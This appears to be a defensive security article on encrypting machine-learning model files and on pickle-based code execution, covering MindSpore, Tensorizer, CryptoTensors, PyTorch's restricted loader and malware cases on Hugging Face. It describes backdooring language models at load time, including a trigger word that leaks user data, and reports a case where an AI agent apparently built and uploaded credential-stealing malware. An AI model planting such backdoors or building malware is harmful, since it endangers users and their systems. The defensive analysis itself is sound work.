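According to Unity, encryption is meant to let only users with the correct key read the model from disk. A game decrypts the model on the player's own computer, so the key has to reach that computer too, and a determined player can extract it. Encryption of this kind therefore does little more than discourage casual copying.

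### Readable copies left on disk

Many model-loading functions take a file or folder path. Hugging Face's Transformers library, for example, normally loads a model from a directory. A developer in a hurry therefore decrypts the model into a temporary directory, loads it from there, and deletes the files afterward.

Any program running under the same account can then read the plaintext files while the model loads. If the process crashes before deleting them, they stay on the drive. Deletion removes only their directory entries, so the data may remain until something overwrites it. A backup or disk snapshot taken while the files exist preserves a readable copy indefinitely.

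The best way to keep a decrypted model off the disk is to use a loader that accepts a buffer. If the loader accepts only a file name, the application can put the decrypted file in a directory that the operating system keeps in memory, with access restricted to one account. The operating system can still move the directory's contents to disk when memory runs short, so swap space needs to be off or encrypted.

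Caches are easier to overlook because they exist to make later starts faster. A download tool may keep every model it fetches in the user's home directory. A build script may decrypt a model and include it in a container image, which puts the plaintext on every machine that pulls the image. OpenVINO can save a compiled model as a file called a blob to avoid compiling it again. According to the documentation, `import_model` can load encrypted blobs, but the sample code passes the opened blob straight to the function without decrypting it. A developer who copies the sample would have to store the blob in plaintext, even if the original model files are encrypted.

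No error message appears when a framework leaves a decrypted copy of the model on disk. To find such copies, a defender can load the model on a test machine, record which files the process writes, and look for any file nearly as large as the model. Repeating the test with a forced crash halfway through will show whether the cleanup works.

### Passing the key to the framework

MindSpore, a machine-learning framework from Huawei, has decryption built in. In MindSpore's *Model Encryption Protection*, which documents version 2.0, the user passes the key and the mode to the ordinary loading function:

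```python
load_checkpoint('lenet_enc.ckpt', dec_key=b'0123456789ABCDEF', dec_mode='AES-GCM')
```

The framework decrypts the file and returns the parameters. It can also encrypt checkpoints as it saves them during training, so an unencrypted checkpoint never has to exist on disk. Using the framework for this is less work than managing buffers. The encryption mode in the example also authenticates the data.

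The key in the example is 16 bytes long, which gives AES-128, while AES-256 needs 32 bytes. AES software commonly selects the variant from the key's length, so a developer who keeps the example's format gets AES-128 without a warning. AES-128 is still strong if the key is random, but the example may also lead developers to use only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F. Sixteen random characters from that set have only 2⁶⁴ possible values, which an attacker making a billion billion guesses per second would try in 18 seconds.

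The companion tool for phones and other small devices adds to the confusion by taking the key in hexadecimal. The example key becomes `30313233343536373839414243444546`, 32 characters that still represent 16 bytes. The user types it on the command line, so it may end up in the command history and the list of running processes. The tool also writes its output as a plaintext model. An owner who encrypts the original and then converts it for a phone app will ship a readable copy unless they protect it in some other way.

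MindSpore users can replace AES-GCM with their own encryption and decryption functions. The templates in the documentation have a comment where the algorithm should go and return the data unchanged. If a developer forgets to fill them in, MindSpore exports a plaintext file with a name like `lenet_enc.mindir` and loads it without an error. According to the documentation, MindSpore doesn't check whether custom functions are correct. A test that only saves and reloads the model would pass, so the test should also confirm that the file is unreadable and that loading fails with a wrong key or a changed byte.

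MindSpore tells Python users to erase the key from memory after use and provides a few lines of code that overwrite it. This is worth doing, but it erases only one copy of the key. A key written into the program, as in the example, also stays on disk with the code.

### Tensorizer in vLLM

Tensorizer, a format and library from the cloud company CoreWeave, is designed to load large models quickly from network storage. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, can stream a Tensorizer file from cloud storage directly to the graphics chips, according to vLLM's *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer*. Streaming removes one opportunity for a plaintext copy, because the file doesn't have to be downloaded to a local disk first.

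Tensorizer encrypts weights with XSalsa20-Poly1305 rather than AES. This cipher combines a keystream generator with an authentication tag and uses 256-bit keys. A random key is as hard to guess as an AES-256 key, but a company whose policy requires AES would need an exception. Tensorizer's *Tensor Encryption* explains that the library splits the weights into chunks of up to 2 MiB and encrypts each one independently, so several processor cores can decrypt different chunks while the rest of the file is still arriving.

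The encryption covers only the weights. CoreWeave's *Tensorizer* warns that the names, data types, shapes and sizes of the tensors are neither encrypted nor authenticated, and that nothing protects the chunks against reordering or truncation.

Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in bfloat16, which takes up 32 MiB, is stored as 16 encrypted chunks of 256 rows each. Someone who can write to the storage could swap two chunks along with their tags, and both would decrypt without error into the wrong rows. Changing the data type in the header from bfloat16 to float16, another 16-bit format, would leave every chunk intact but change how every number is read. For example, the bytes 3F00 represent 0.5 in bfloat16 but 1.75 in float16. Decryption wouldn't detect this change, though later code might reject the unexpected type.

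vLLM has an optional setting that compares each tensor with a hash stored in the file. This catches damage in transit. It doesn't stop an attacker, who can compute a new hash after making a change because the hashes involve no key. Owners who need protection against tampering should sign the complete file and verify the signature before loading.

Tensorizer does prevent one simple attack, replacing an encrypted model with a plaintext one. If the user requests decryption and the file contains unencrypted weights, the library rejects them.

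vLLM reads the key from a file whose location the operator specifies, either on the local disk or in S3. For a key file in S3, it uses the same credentials as for the model. An intruder who steals those credentials can then fetch both, and the encryption adds nothing against that intruder. The command-line examples in the Tensorizer documentation also save `encrypted.tensors` and `encrypted.tensors.key` in the same folder, which is fine for trying out the software and dangerous if someone uploads the whole folder. Operators can avoid the problem by giving vLLM a local path and having a separate secrets service deliver the key there at startup, under different credentials.

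The current vLLM code also leaves some parts of a deployment unencrypted. Its helper function for saving LoRA adapters, which are small files of changes that customize a base model, uses Tensorizer but passes no encryption settings. The adapter may be the only confidential part of a model built on public weights. Tensorizer also doesn't encrypt the configuration files saved with a model.

Tensorizer can derive a key from a passphrase instead of generating a random one, using Argon2id, a function designed to make each guess slow and memory-intensive. At the default setting, one derivation takes about half a second and 256 MiB on a 3.2 GHz processor, while the minimum setting takes 0.05 milliseconds. An attacker could test a million common passphrases on such a processor in about six days at the default setting, or in 50 seconds at the minimum. Tensorizer therefore recommends random keys wherever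 possible. vLLM's loader accepts only a binary key, so an operator who starts from a passphrase must still save the derived key.

### How CryptoTensors opens a file

CryptoTensors gives every tensor its own data key and encrypts these keys with a master key. It stores the initialization vectors, tags and encrypted data keys in the header. They add about 0.25 kilobytes per tensor, or 99 kilobytes for Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters and 399 tensors.

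Zhu and colleagues describe the following sequence for loading a file:

1. The loader reads the header and looks for a field called `__crypto_keys__`. If the field is absent, the loader treats the file as ordinary safetensors.
2. It uses the address in that field to fetch the public signing key, and verifies the signature on the header.
3. It evaluates the local policy, a short set of rules in the header about where the model may run.
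4. It fetches the master key. If the key is on a remote key broker, the loader sends the broker the header and measurements of the machine. The broker verifies the header, evaluates a second policy, and returns the master key if the machine qualifies.
5. When a program first accesses a tensor, the loader decrypts it with its data key and checks the tag. It keeps the plaintext in memory for later accesses.

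A program that uses only some of the tensors never decrypts the others. The separate data keys also let the owner replace the master key without re-encrypting the weights, by re-encrypting only the 399 short data keys and signing the new header. Someone who has already obtained the old data keys can still decrypt the tensors after this change.

In the cloud storage arrangement, the key service keeps the master key and returns only data keys, but the CryptoTensors broker sends the master key itself. A server that receives it can decrypt every model protected by that key, so owners should use a different master key for each model or customer.

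The local policy runs on the user's machine, so someone who controls that machine and has the master key can use software that ignores it. In version 0.2.3 of CryptoTensors, the default policy allows everything. The evaluation function also doesn't yet pass any information about the machine to the rules, so a rule that requires a particular device would never be satisfied. Only the broker's policy can keep a model from an unapproved machine, because the broker withholds the key until that policy is satisfied.

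The owner can also encrypt only some tensors. Zhu and colleagues suggest encrypting just the proprietary or fine-tuned parts, and found that encrypting a random 10 percent of the tensors in Qwen3-8B added about 5 percent to the time it took to save the model. But this leaves the other tensors readable, and anyone who can write to the file could change them undetected, because the signature covers only the header and, in the format they describe, the header contains tags only for encrypted tensors.

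CryptoTensors offers a replacement package that installs under the name `safetensors`, so existing programs can load encrypted files without changes. If a routine update later restores the original package, these programs can still open the encrypted files because the layout is the same, but they will load the ciphertext as if it were weights. The model would then produce nonsense or invalid numbers, with no decryption error in the logs.

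### Trust in the signing key

The signature check in step 2 uses a public key whose address comes from the file being checked. The file's header can specify a local file, a web address or a key broker. This saves users from configuring keys by hand, but an attacker can sign a different header with a new key and include the address of the matching public key. A public key stored next to the model has the same weakness.

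The header may instead contain a chain of certificates that authenticate the key, as certificates do for a website. They help only if the loader already trusts the authority at the end of the chain and checks that the certificate contains the name it expects.

The broker also needs its own record of which signing key belongs to each model, to keep the model secret. A thief with a copy of the file can't decrypt it, but can replace the remote policy with one that allows everyone, sign the new header with a new key, and send that header to the broker. If the broker took the signing key's address from the header, it would accept the signature and release the real master key. Zhu and colleagues assume a trustworthy broker and leave its design for later work, so anyone who builds one has to include this record of signing keys.

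The key lookup in CryptoTensors 0.2.3 shows how the problem can arise in practice. It tries a list of key providers in turn until one has a suitable key. One provider reads keys from an environment variable, which the operator controls. Another, active by default in builds that include it, reads them from local files and accepts any absolute path in the header. From the code, it appears that a header with an unknown key identifier would make the lookup continue to the file provider, which would read a key file that an attacker had placed on the machine, perhaps in the same download as the model. This could happen even when an operator has put the only trusted signing key in the environment variable and assumes that the loader will accept no other.

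The program can close this gap by passing the encryption key and the signing key directly in CryptoTensors' deserialization settings, in which case the library does not use the providers. Operators who want to keep the automatic lookup can instead remove the file provider from the list.

The same library checks its own plug-ins more strictly. Before loading a plug-in that supplies keys, it verifies the plug-in's signature with a public key written into the library's source code, so an attacker can't replace the public key by replacing the plug-in.

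Even a correctly configured signing key doesn't protect a loader that also accepts unsigned files. Under step 1, an attacker with write access could replace the encrypted model with an ordinary safetensors file that has no `__crypto_keys__` field, and the loader would skip the signature check, the policy check and decryption. An owner who expects only encrypted models should make the program refuse any file without that field, as Tensorizer refuses unencrypted weights when the user has supplied a key.

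### The cost of decryption

Zhu and colleagues measured what their format costs in Transformers and vLLM. For Qwen3-8B, they compared plain safetensors files with fully encrypted ones that use AES-256 in GCM mode:

| Measurement | Safetensors | CryptoTensors, encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Loading time in Transformers | 4.6 s | 25.6 s |
| Loading time in vLLM | 1.7 s | 27.1 s |
| Generation speed in Transformers | 22.0 tokens/s | 22.3 tokens/s |
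| Generation speed in vLLM | 115.9 tokens/s | 112.9 tokens/s |
| Main memory at peak in Transformers | 5.3 GiB | 8.7 GiB |

Encryption hardly changes generation speed because the model runs on decrypted weights once it is loaded. Loading takes much longer, and the paper understates the slowdown for vLLM. Its text gives an average slowdown of about eight times, but the loading times it reports for six models give an average of 13 times.

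AES accounts for very little of the delay. In a PyTorch test, loading a single tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055. The program spent 0.185 seconds copying the encrypted data into a new buffer and 0.168 turning the result into a Python object. Memory use peaked at nearly 900 MiB because the program held three copies at once. At the measured speed, decrypting all of Qwen3-8B would take about three seconds, while the total delay in Transformers was 21 seconds.

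Other designs avoid most of the copying. Tensorizer can decrypt each chunk in place because the ciphertext is the same length as the plaintext, and its documentation reports 31 GiB per second on about 26 processor cores. Decrypting Qwen3-8B at that rate would take half a second. CryptoTensors has also changed since the paper. Version 0.2.3 encrypts in 2 MiB chunks by default and shares the decrypted buffer with Python instead of copying it, so it probably loads models faster than the paper reports.

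The test conditions also exaggerate the relative slowdown. The test machine stored the models on an ordinary hard disk, which would need about a minute to read the 15 GiB of Qwen3-8B. The 4.6-second loading time is possible only if the operating system still had the file in memory from an earlier run. On a first start from such a disk, the extra 21 seconds would be a much smaller relative increase.

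This delay matters little for a server that loads a model once and runs for weeks, but it matters more for services that start new servers whenever demand rises, because users have to wait for the model to load. Operators of these services may decide to keep a decrypted copy on a fast local disk, which would undo the protection. Copying the data in memory fewer times is a safer way to save time and, according to these measurements, more effective than choosing a faster cipher or a shorter key.

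The following table compares the arrangements, assuming that the application leaves no temporary files or caches behind.

| Arrangement | What it encrypts | What it authenticates | Where plaintext appears | Who sees the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-disk encryption | Everything on the disk | Usually nothing | In every authorized program that reads the file, including backup software | The operating system |
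| Cloud storage encryption | Every stored file | At most, the data on the provider's disks | In the storage service and every authorized download | The storage service sees the data key, and the key service holds the master key |
| Decryption into a buffer or stream (PyTorch, OpenVINO, Unity) | The whole file | The whole file if the application uses GCM, nothing in Unity's sample | In the application's memory | The application |
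| Built-in decryption (MindSpore) | The checkpoint or exported model | The whole file with AES-GCM | In the process's memory, and on disk after conversion for small devices | The application and the framework |
| Tensorizer in vLLM | The weights only | The contents of each chunk, but not the order of chunks or the tensors' names, types and shapes | In the memory of the server and its graphics chips | vLLM and anyone who can read the key file |
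| CryptoTensors | All tensors, or those the owner selects | The header and the encrypted tensors, provided the loader has the right signing key | In the process's memory, from the first access to each tensor | The loading process and the key broker, if there is one |

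## How loading a decrypted pickle file runs code

Once a pickle file is decrypted, the loader carries out its instructions, including any function calls.

The documentation for Python's *pickle* module tells users to unpickle only data they trust, and suggests a keyed hash to detect tampering. An AES-GCM tag also detects tampering, but it doesn't show whether the person who wrote the file can be trusted.

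### The pickle machine

Python loads a pickle with a small interpreter called the pickle machine, which reads the file's instructions, or opcodes, in order. It keeps unfinished objects on a stack, adding and removing them at the top. It also keeps a numbered list of the objects it has built, so that two layers that shared an array before saving still share it after loading. At the STOP opcode, the machine returns the object on top of the stack.

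The virtual machine that loads a pickle has no conditions, loops or arithmetic, according to *Never a dill moment*, an article by the security company Trail of Bits. But the machine can import and call functions from Python's libraries, including `exec`, which runs a string as Python code. A pickle can therefore contain an entire program as an ordinary string.

Most opcodes create plain values such as numbers, strings and lists. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, sort the security-sensitive ones into three groups:

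- Import opcodes fetch a function or class. GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL find it by its module and name, while extension opcodes find it by a number in a registry.
- Invocation opcodes call what the machine has imported. REDUCE calls a function with arguments, NEWOBJ creates an instance of a class, and BUILD restores an object's saved state, which may run one of the object's methods.
- Alteration opcodes such as APPEND and SETITEM change an existing object, possibly one that the rest of the program also uses.

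An import can be dangerous even without a call, because Python runs a module's top-level code the first time a program imports it. An attacker could exploit this if the same download puts Python files in a folder that the interpreter searches.

The following code pickles a toy model with one harmless function call in it:

```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return print, ("hello from the file",)

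model = {"greeting": Greeting(), "weights": [0.5, -0.25]}
plain = pickle.dumps(model)
```

A class can define a `__reduce__` method to control how pickle saves its objects. The method returns a function and the arguments that should rebuild the object at load time. Here it returns `print` and a line of text. The pickle is 106 bytes long, and the machine processes it as follows (the table leaves out markers and bookkeeping):

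| Opcodes | What the machine does | Stack afterward, top at the right |
|---|---|---|
| EMPTY_DICT | Creates an empty dictionary | `{}` |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE, three times | Adds three strings | `{}`, `"greeting"`, `"builtins"`, `"print"` |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Takes the top two strings and imports `print` from the module `builtins` | `{}`, `"greeting"`, the function `print` |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE, TUPLE1 | Adds the argument | `{}`, `"greeting"`, the function `print`, `("hello from the file",)` |
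| REDUCE | Calls `print` with the argument, so the line appears on the screen | `{}`, `"greeting"`, `None` |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE, EMPTY_LIST, BINFLOAT twice, APPENDS | Adds the name and values of the weights | `{}`, `"greeting"`, `None`, `"weights"`, `[0.5, -0.25]` |
| SETITEMS | Puts both entries into the dictionary | `{"greeting": None, "weights": [0.5, -0.25]}` |
| STOP | Returns the dictionary | Empty |

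The file contains neither the `Greeting` class nor the code for `print`. Pickle stores functions and classes by name only, so the machine that loads the file must supply them. This restricts attackers very little, since every Python installation includes `print` and `exec`.

The command `python -m pickletools` followed by a file name lists a pickle's opcodes without executing them. Someone inspecting a suspicious model could easily confuse it with `python -m pickle`, which displays the contents by loading the file and therefore runs any calls in it.

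### Why pickle needs function calls

Some objects can't be rebuilt from stored values alone. The Python documentation gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line. An open file can't be pickled, so the pickle stores the file's name and the current line number, and a method reopens the file at that line on loading. In a machine-learning example from *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a tensor's `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads the weights from a separate file. Because a pickle stores functions and classes only by name, developers can also fix a bug in a class and still load objects they saved before the fix.

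Ordinary models therefore use the same opcodes as malicious ones. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2024) reports 3,775 uses of `getattr` in pickle-based models on Hugging Face. This function fetches part of an object by name, which an attacker could use to reach something dangerous. Zhao and colleagues examined the arguments and found no malicious use. A loader that refused every function call would be safe from this kind of attack, but it couldn't load an ordinary PyTorch model.

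### Where the pickle sits in a model file

Since version 1.6.0, PyTorch's `torch.save` has by default written an uncompressed ZIP archive. The PyTorch documentation gives this layout:

```
checkpoint.pth
├── data.pkl
├── byteorder
├── data/
│   ├── 0
│   ├── 1
│   └── …
└── version
```

The files in `data/` contain the raw numbers, one file for each block of storage. `byteorder` records the order in which the saving machine stored the bytes of each number, and `version` contains a version number. Everything else about the saved object is in `data.pkl`. For each tensor, this pickle imports a PyTorch function for rebuilding tensors and calls it with the shape, the data type and a reference to one of the files in `data/`. Loading an archive therefore involves function calls even if it contains only weights.

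Loading the raw numbers can't call a function, so attackers inject code into `data.pkl`. In a model of many gigabytes, `data.pkl` is usually a tiny part of the archive, and a few hundred extra bytes are easy to overlook. If the developer saved the whole model rather than just its weights, `data.pkl` also names the class of every layer, so an unfamiliar name stands out less.

Other formats contain pickles. Joblib, which scikit-learn users often choose, extends pickle to handle large arrays efficiently, and dill extends it to more kinds of Python object. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) point out in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* that an attacker can inject code into both the same way as into a plain pickle. Checkpoints from NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for building models, are TAR archives that contain a pickle-based checkpoint.

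Older Keras models in the HDF5 format can also carry code in Lambda layers, as `.keras` files can. The code is bytecode stored in marshal, a more primitive format than pickle that Python uses for its compiled `.pyc` files, so a search for pickles alone would miss it. The Lambda layer contains the attacker's function itself, whereas a pickle needs a call such as `exec` to run new code.

File extensions don't reliably show which models contain pickles, so an owner who wants to know has to inspect the files' contents. Qin and colleagues examined 1,266 files on Hugging Face that had extensions associated with pickle but no valid scan result. They found that 685 were pickle-based and 580 didn't need pickle to load, and they couldn't access the remaining one.

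### An encrypted file that prints a line

Suppose a company receives the toy model from an outside author and encrypts it with AES-256-GCM. The variable `plain` contains the 106-byte pickle from the earlier example:

```python
import os
from cryptography.hazmat.primitives.ciphers.aead import AESGCM

key = AESGCM.generate_key(bit_length=256)
nonce = os.urandom(12)
label = b"model A, version 5"

with open("model.pkl.enc", "wb") as f:
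    f.write(nonce + AESGCM(key).encrypt(nonce, plain, label))
```

Later, a server obtains the key from a key service, decrypts the file and loads the model:

```python
sealed = open("model.pkl.enc", "rb").read()
plain = AESGCM(key).decrypt(sealed[:12], sealed[12:], label)
print("tag valid")
loaded = pickle.loads(plain)
print("returned:", loaded)
```

The server's output is:

```
tag valid
hello from the file
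returned: {'greeting': None, 'weights': [0.5, -0.25]}
```

The second line comes from the file. It appears after the tag check has succeeded and before `pickle.loads` has returned anything. The company might also have signed the plaintext before encrypting it, which the code leaves out. In that case, the checks would go as follows:

| Step | Result | Why nothing failed |
|---|---|---|
| The author pickles the model | 106 bytes and no error | Pickle accepts any function it can find by name, and `print` qualifies. |
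| The company signs the plaintext | A valid signature | The signing tool hashes the bytes without interpreting them. |
| The company encrypts the file | 134 bytes: a 12-byte nonce, 106 bytes of ciphertext and a 16-byte tag | AES-GCM encrypts any bytes. |
| An auditor inspects the storage | The model is encrypted with AES-256, and a malware scan finds nothing | Both results are correct, but the scanner saw only ciphertext. |
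| The server decrypts the file | The tag is valid | The server has the right key and label, and nobody has changed the file. |
| The server verifies the signature | The signature is valid and the hash matches | The author added the call before the company signed the file. |
| The server loads the pickle | The line appears, and the loader returns a dictionary without an error | Every opcode is valid and `print` exists on the server. |

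The server could also test the returned model, for example by checking the names and shapes of its tensors or measuring its accuracy, but by then the call has already run. In the toy model, the call to `print` leaves a visible clue, the value `None`, but an attacker could easily avoid leaving one.

A pickle file can also run code when it fails to load. The pickle machine executes opcodes in order, so if the author had replaced the final STOP with an invalid byte, the machine would still print the line before reporting an error. If a server reports that a model of doubtful origin is corrupt, code from the file may already have run.

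The example uses Python's own loader, which by default imports any function or class named in a pickle. PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, would not have imported `print`.

### What injected code can do

Code from a pickle runs inside the process that loads the model, with that process's permissions. On a typical model server, it can read the service's files and environment variables, start other programs and open network connections. It may also find other decrypted models or decryption keys in the process's memory.

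The attacker usually doesn't know in advance what the victim's system will allow. A firewall may block outgoing connections, and a sandbox may hide most files. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, published in June 2024, describes a technique called Sleepy Pickle that avoids this problem by attacking the model itself. The injected code has access to the model in any environment because it runs while the loader is building the model.

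The attacker takes a working model and adds code to its pickle. When the victim loads the file, the code changes some of the weights in memory or replaces the functions that process inputs and outputs, and the loader returns the altered model. Loading doesn't change the file on disk, which still contains the original weights, so comparing them with a clean copy shows no difference even though the running model behaves differently. A hash of the whole file would reveal the added code, but only if the victim has a trustworthy hash from before the attacker changed the file.

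Trail of Bits built three demonstrations:

- The first changed a small number of weights in the language model GPT-2-XL so that it claimed drinking bleach cures the flu, while the rest of its knowledge stayed intact. The added code increased the size of the file by less than 0.1 percent. It checked the computer's time zone before acting, so a test in another region could have found nothing wrong.
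- Another recorded the private data that users submitted to a model. When someone entered a secret trigger word, the model included the stolen data in its answer. A firewall wouldn't stop this, because the data leaves through the application's normal interface.
- The last added malicious links to the summaries that a model wrote of web pages.

These attacks would work inside a sandbox with no network access, as long as the application passes the model's answers on to users. A malicious preprocessing object, or another malicious pickle loaded in the same process, could also alter a model that arrived safely in a separate file.

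Saving the model again may not remove the code. In the second part of the article, Trail of Bits demonstrated a variant that copies itself into later versions when the user saves the model with pickle. A company that fine-tuned such a model could then sign and encrypt the result as its own work, with the attacker's code still inside.

### Attacks found on Hugging Face

Kellas and colleagues note that warnings about untrusted pickles date back to at least 2011. Malicious models on public hubs are more recent. In a 2024 study, Zhao and colleagues built a detection system and ran it for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It identified 91 of 705,991 models as malicious, about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers.

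The system ran for three months, but the 91 models it found were published between March 2022 and June 2024, or about three a month, with the largest shares in the first two quarters of 2024. The true number may be higher or lower, because the system could count only the attacks it was able to detect, and the 91 include researchers' proof-of-concept models that did no direct harm.

One of the models, a PyTorch file in a repository called `baller10`, opened a reverse shell as soon as someone loaded it. A reverse shell is a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's, through which the attacker can enter commands. Firewalls often let it through because the victim's computer starts it. The code had separate versions for Windows and Unix-like systems. The same account published ten malicious models, which connected to addresses in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland.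 Their pages described them as research and warned against downloading them, but the connections worked.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs discovered two more malicious pickles on Hugging Face, both containing reverse shells. *nullifAI*, an entry in the open-source foundation CNCF's catalog of supply-chain attacks, reports that Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of disclosure. It also notes that broken pickle files could still run malicious code, as in the example with the invalid last byte.

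Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes an attack that gave an attacker lasting remote access to victims' computers. The attacker uploaded several `.pth` files to Hugging Face. When a victim opened one with `torch.load`, the pickle ran a shell command that downloaded a script and executed it without saving it to disk. The script then downloaded a Linux remote access trojan, which is malware that lets an attacker control a computer from a distance. In one case, the trojan came from the same Hugging Face account. It contacted its operator through Cloudflare Tunnel, a legitimate service that hides a server's real address.

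The files should have looked suspicious before anyone loaded them. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about them, and two were only 495 bytes long, enough for at most 247 weights at two bytes each. Comparing a file's size with the expected number of weights is a quick check that works even on ciphertext, but it won't catch an attacker who adds code to a real model, as Trail of Bits did.

The most recent case dates from November 24, 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the security company JFrog. An account uploaded a fake model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. Two pickle files carried copies of the program, and the repository also included ways to run it without pickle. The program collected environment variables, which often contain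 passwords and keys, along with the token that gives a service access to its Kubernetes cluster. It then uploaded this data to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. Because a model server may contact Hugging Face for legitimate reasons, this traffic would be harder to notice than a connection to an unknown address.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the malware. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's machine and published the agent's API key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims. PyTorch's default settings would have blocked the two pickle files.

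### How many models still use pickle

Published estimates of pickle's share differ widely, mainly because the researchers counted different groups of models on Hugging Face:

| Study | Models counted | Share with pickle |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, July 2024 | All accessible models, by file extension | Over 55 percent |
| Kellas and colleagues, March 2025 | Repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads | 44.9 percent |
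| Qin and colleagues, October 2026 | Repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with over 1,000 monthly downloads | 9.3 percent |

The newest figure, 9.3 percent, comes from 929 of 10,023 repositories, which together contained 9,544 pickle-based files. Every repository that Qin and colleagues counted is newer than Kellas and colleagues' last measurement, so the two samples don't overlap, and the figures don't show that pickle's share of all popular models fell from 44.9 to 9.3 percent. Most publishers of popular new models now seem to avoid pickle, but many older models remain available in that format.

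The counting method probably explains little of the gap. Kellas and colleagues counted by file extension, which can include files that aren't pickles. But when Qin and colleagues checked their own list of 10,125 suspected files, they removed only 580, or about 6 percent.

Qin and colleagues found new pickle-based models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month. Accepting models only from well-known organizations would reduce the risk of a malicious author, but it would still let pickle files in.

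Download figures can exaggerate how often people load pickles. Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Kellas and colleagues found that about 1.7 billion of those monthly downloads were for repositories that also offered safetensors, so many of those users may never have loaded the pickle version. Repositories with only pickle models still had over 400 million downloads a month, and they included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

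Publishers often keep the pickle file for compatibility after adding a safetensors version. A user who downloads the entire repository gets both, and an old script may load the pickle without anyone noticing. Downloading only the safetensors file, or deleting the pickle before encrypting the folder, removes that risk.

These figures cover only public models. A company's encrypted archive may well contain a larger share of pickle files than the newest models on Hugging Face, because it keeps old checkpoints and `torch.save` still writes pickle by default.

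## Loaders that restrict what a model file may do

An owner of old pickle files can open them with a restricted loader, which reads the same format but checks every function or class that a file references and stops if any is unexpected. The loader can run this check only after decryption, because the names are unreadable in ciphertext.

Python's pickle module lets a program replace the method that looks up names, so a simple restricted loader takes only a few lines:

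```python
import io
import pickle
from collections import OrderedDict

ALLOWED = {("collections", "OrderedDict"): OrderedDict}

class RestrictedLoader(pickle.Unpickler):
    def find_class(self, module, name):
        if (module, name) not in ALLOWED:
            raise pickle.UnpicklingError(f"{module}.{name} is not allowed")
        return ALLOWED[module, name]

RestrictedLoader(io.BytesIO(plain)).load()
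```

Here `plain` is the decrypted toy model whose pickle calls `print`. When the pickle machine reaches the opcode that imports `print`, it runs `find_class`, which raises the error "builtins.print is not allowed". The call comes later in the file, so the greeting never appears.

`ALLOWED` is an allowlist, so a forgotten entry stops a harmless model from loading, whereas a forgotten entry in a denylist lets an attack through. Python's libraries also contain too many functions for anyone to list all the dangerous ones. But an allowlist produces more errors for ordinary users, who may respond by turning the check off.

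### How PyTorch's `weights_only` setting works

PyTorch added a restricted loader to `torch.load` in version 1.13, in November 2022. PyTorch's description of the change, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, gives a short allowlist of tensors, their storage, and basic Python types such as numbers, strings and lists. At first, users had to request the restriction with `weights_only=True`. After a trial in the nightly test builds, it became the default in version 2.6, a change that Kellas and colleagues date to November 2024.

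According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2017, last updated October 2025), `torch.load` doesn't turn the restriction on by default if a program passes its own `pickle_module`, for example to read files saved with dill.

The code of the loader is in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*. In version 2.6.0, it applies these checks:

| Opcode | Check |
|---|---|
| GLOBAL (import) | The name must be on PyTorch's allowlist or among the names the user has approved. |
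| REDUCE (call a function) | The function must be on one of those two lists. |
| NEWOBJ (create an object) | The class must be on one of those two lists. |
| BUILD (restore an object's state) | The object must be a tensor, a parameter, an ordered dictionary or another allowed type. |
| APPEND, APPENDS | The object must be a list. |
| SETITEM, SETITEMS | None |

When a file names an object, the loader looks up the name in a dictionary of objects already in memory and never imports a module to find it. The dictionary includes tensor types, a few Python containers and about a dozen functions for rebuilding tensors, and an ordinary checkpoint needs little else.

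Some legitimate models need other classes, which a program can approve with `torch.serialization.add_safe_globals`. Approving a function lets a file call it with any arguments. The approval lasts until the process ends or the program clears the list, so a server that approves a function for one customer's model also approves it for every model it loads afterward. The context manager `safe_globals` is better because it withdraws the approval when its block of code ends. The loader refuses everything from `os`, `sys` and two related modules, even if the user has approved it. That blocklist doesn't include `builtins`, so a careless user could still approve `exec`.

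### Code execution despite the restriction

In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a model file could run an attacker's code even when the user loaded it with `weights_only=True`. The flaw became public in April 2025 and is numbered CVE-2025-32434 in the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a record in an open vulnerability database, gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and lists version 2.6.0 as the fix.

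The fuller advisory, OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), credits Ji'an Zhou with finding the flaw but doesn't explain its cause. `torch.load` can receive an archive in TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model's program along with its weights. PyTorch's *Detect TorchScript archives in torch.load* describes an older change that passes such archives to a different function, `torch.jit.load`. The source code of the fixed version, 2.6.0, blocks this when `weights_only` is on, and also blocks an old format based on TAR archives. An allowlist in one loader doesn't protect against a file that is passed to another, so one of these routes may have been the cause.

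Other projects had relied on the setting, including vLLM, whose developers added `weights_only=True` to their calls after an earlier vulnerability. They explained in a follow-up advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357*, that this didn't solve the problem with older versions of PyTorch. Anyone reviewing a model server therefore has to check the installed PyTorch version as well as the code.

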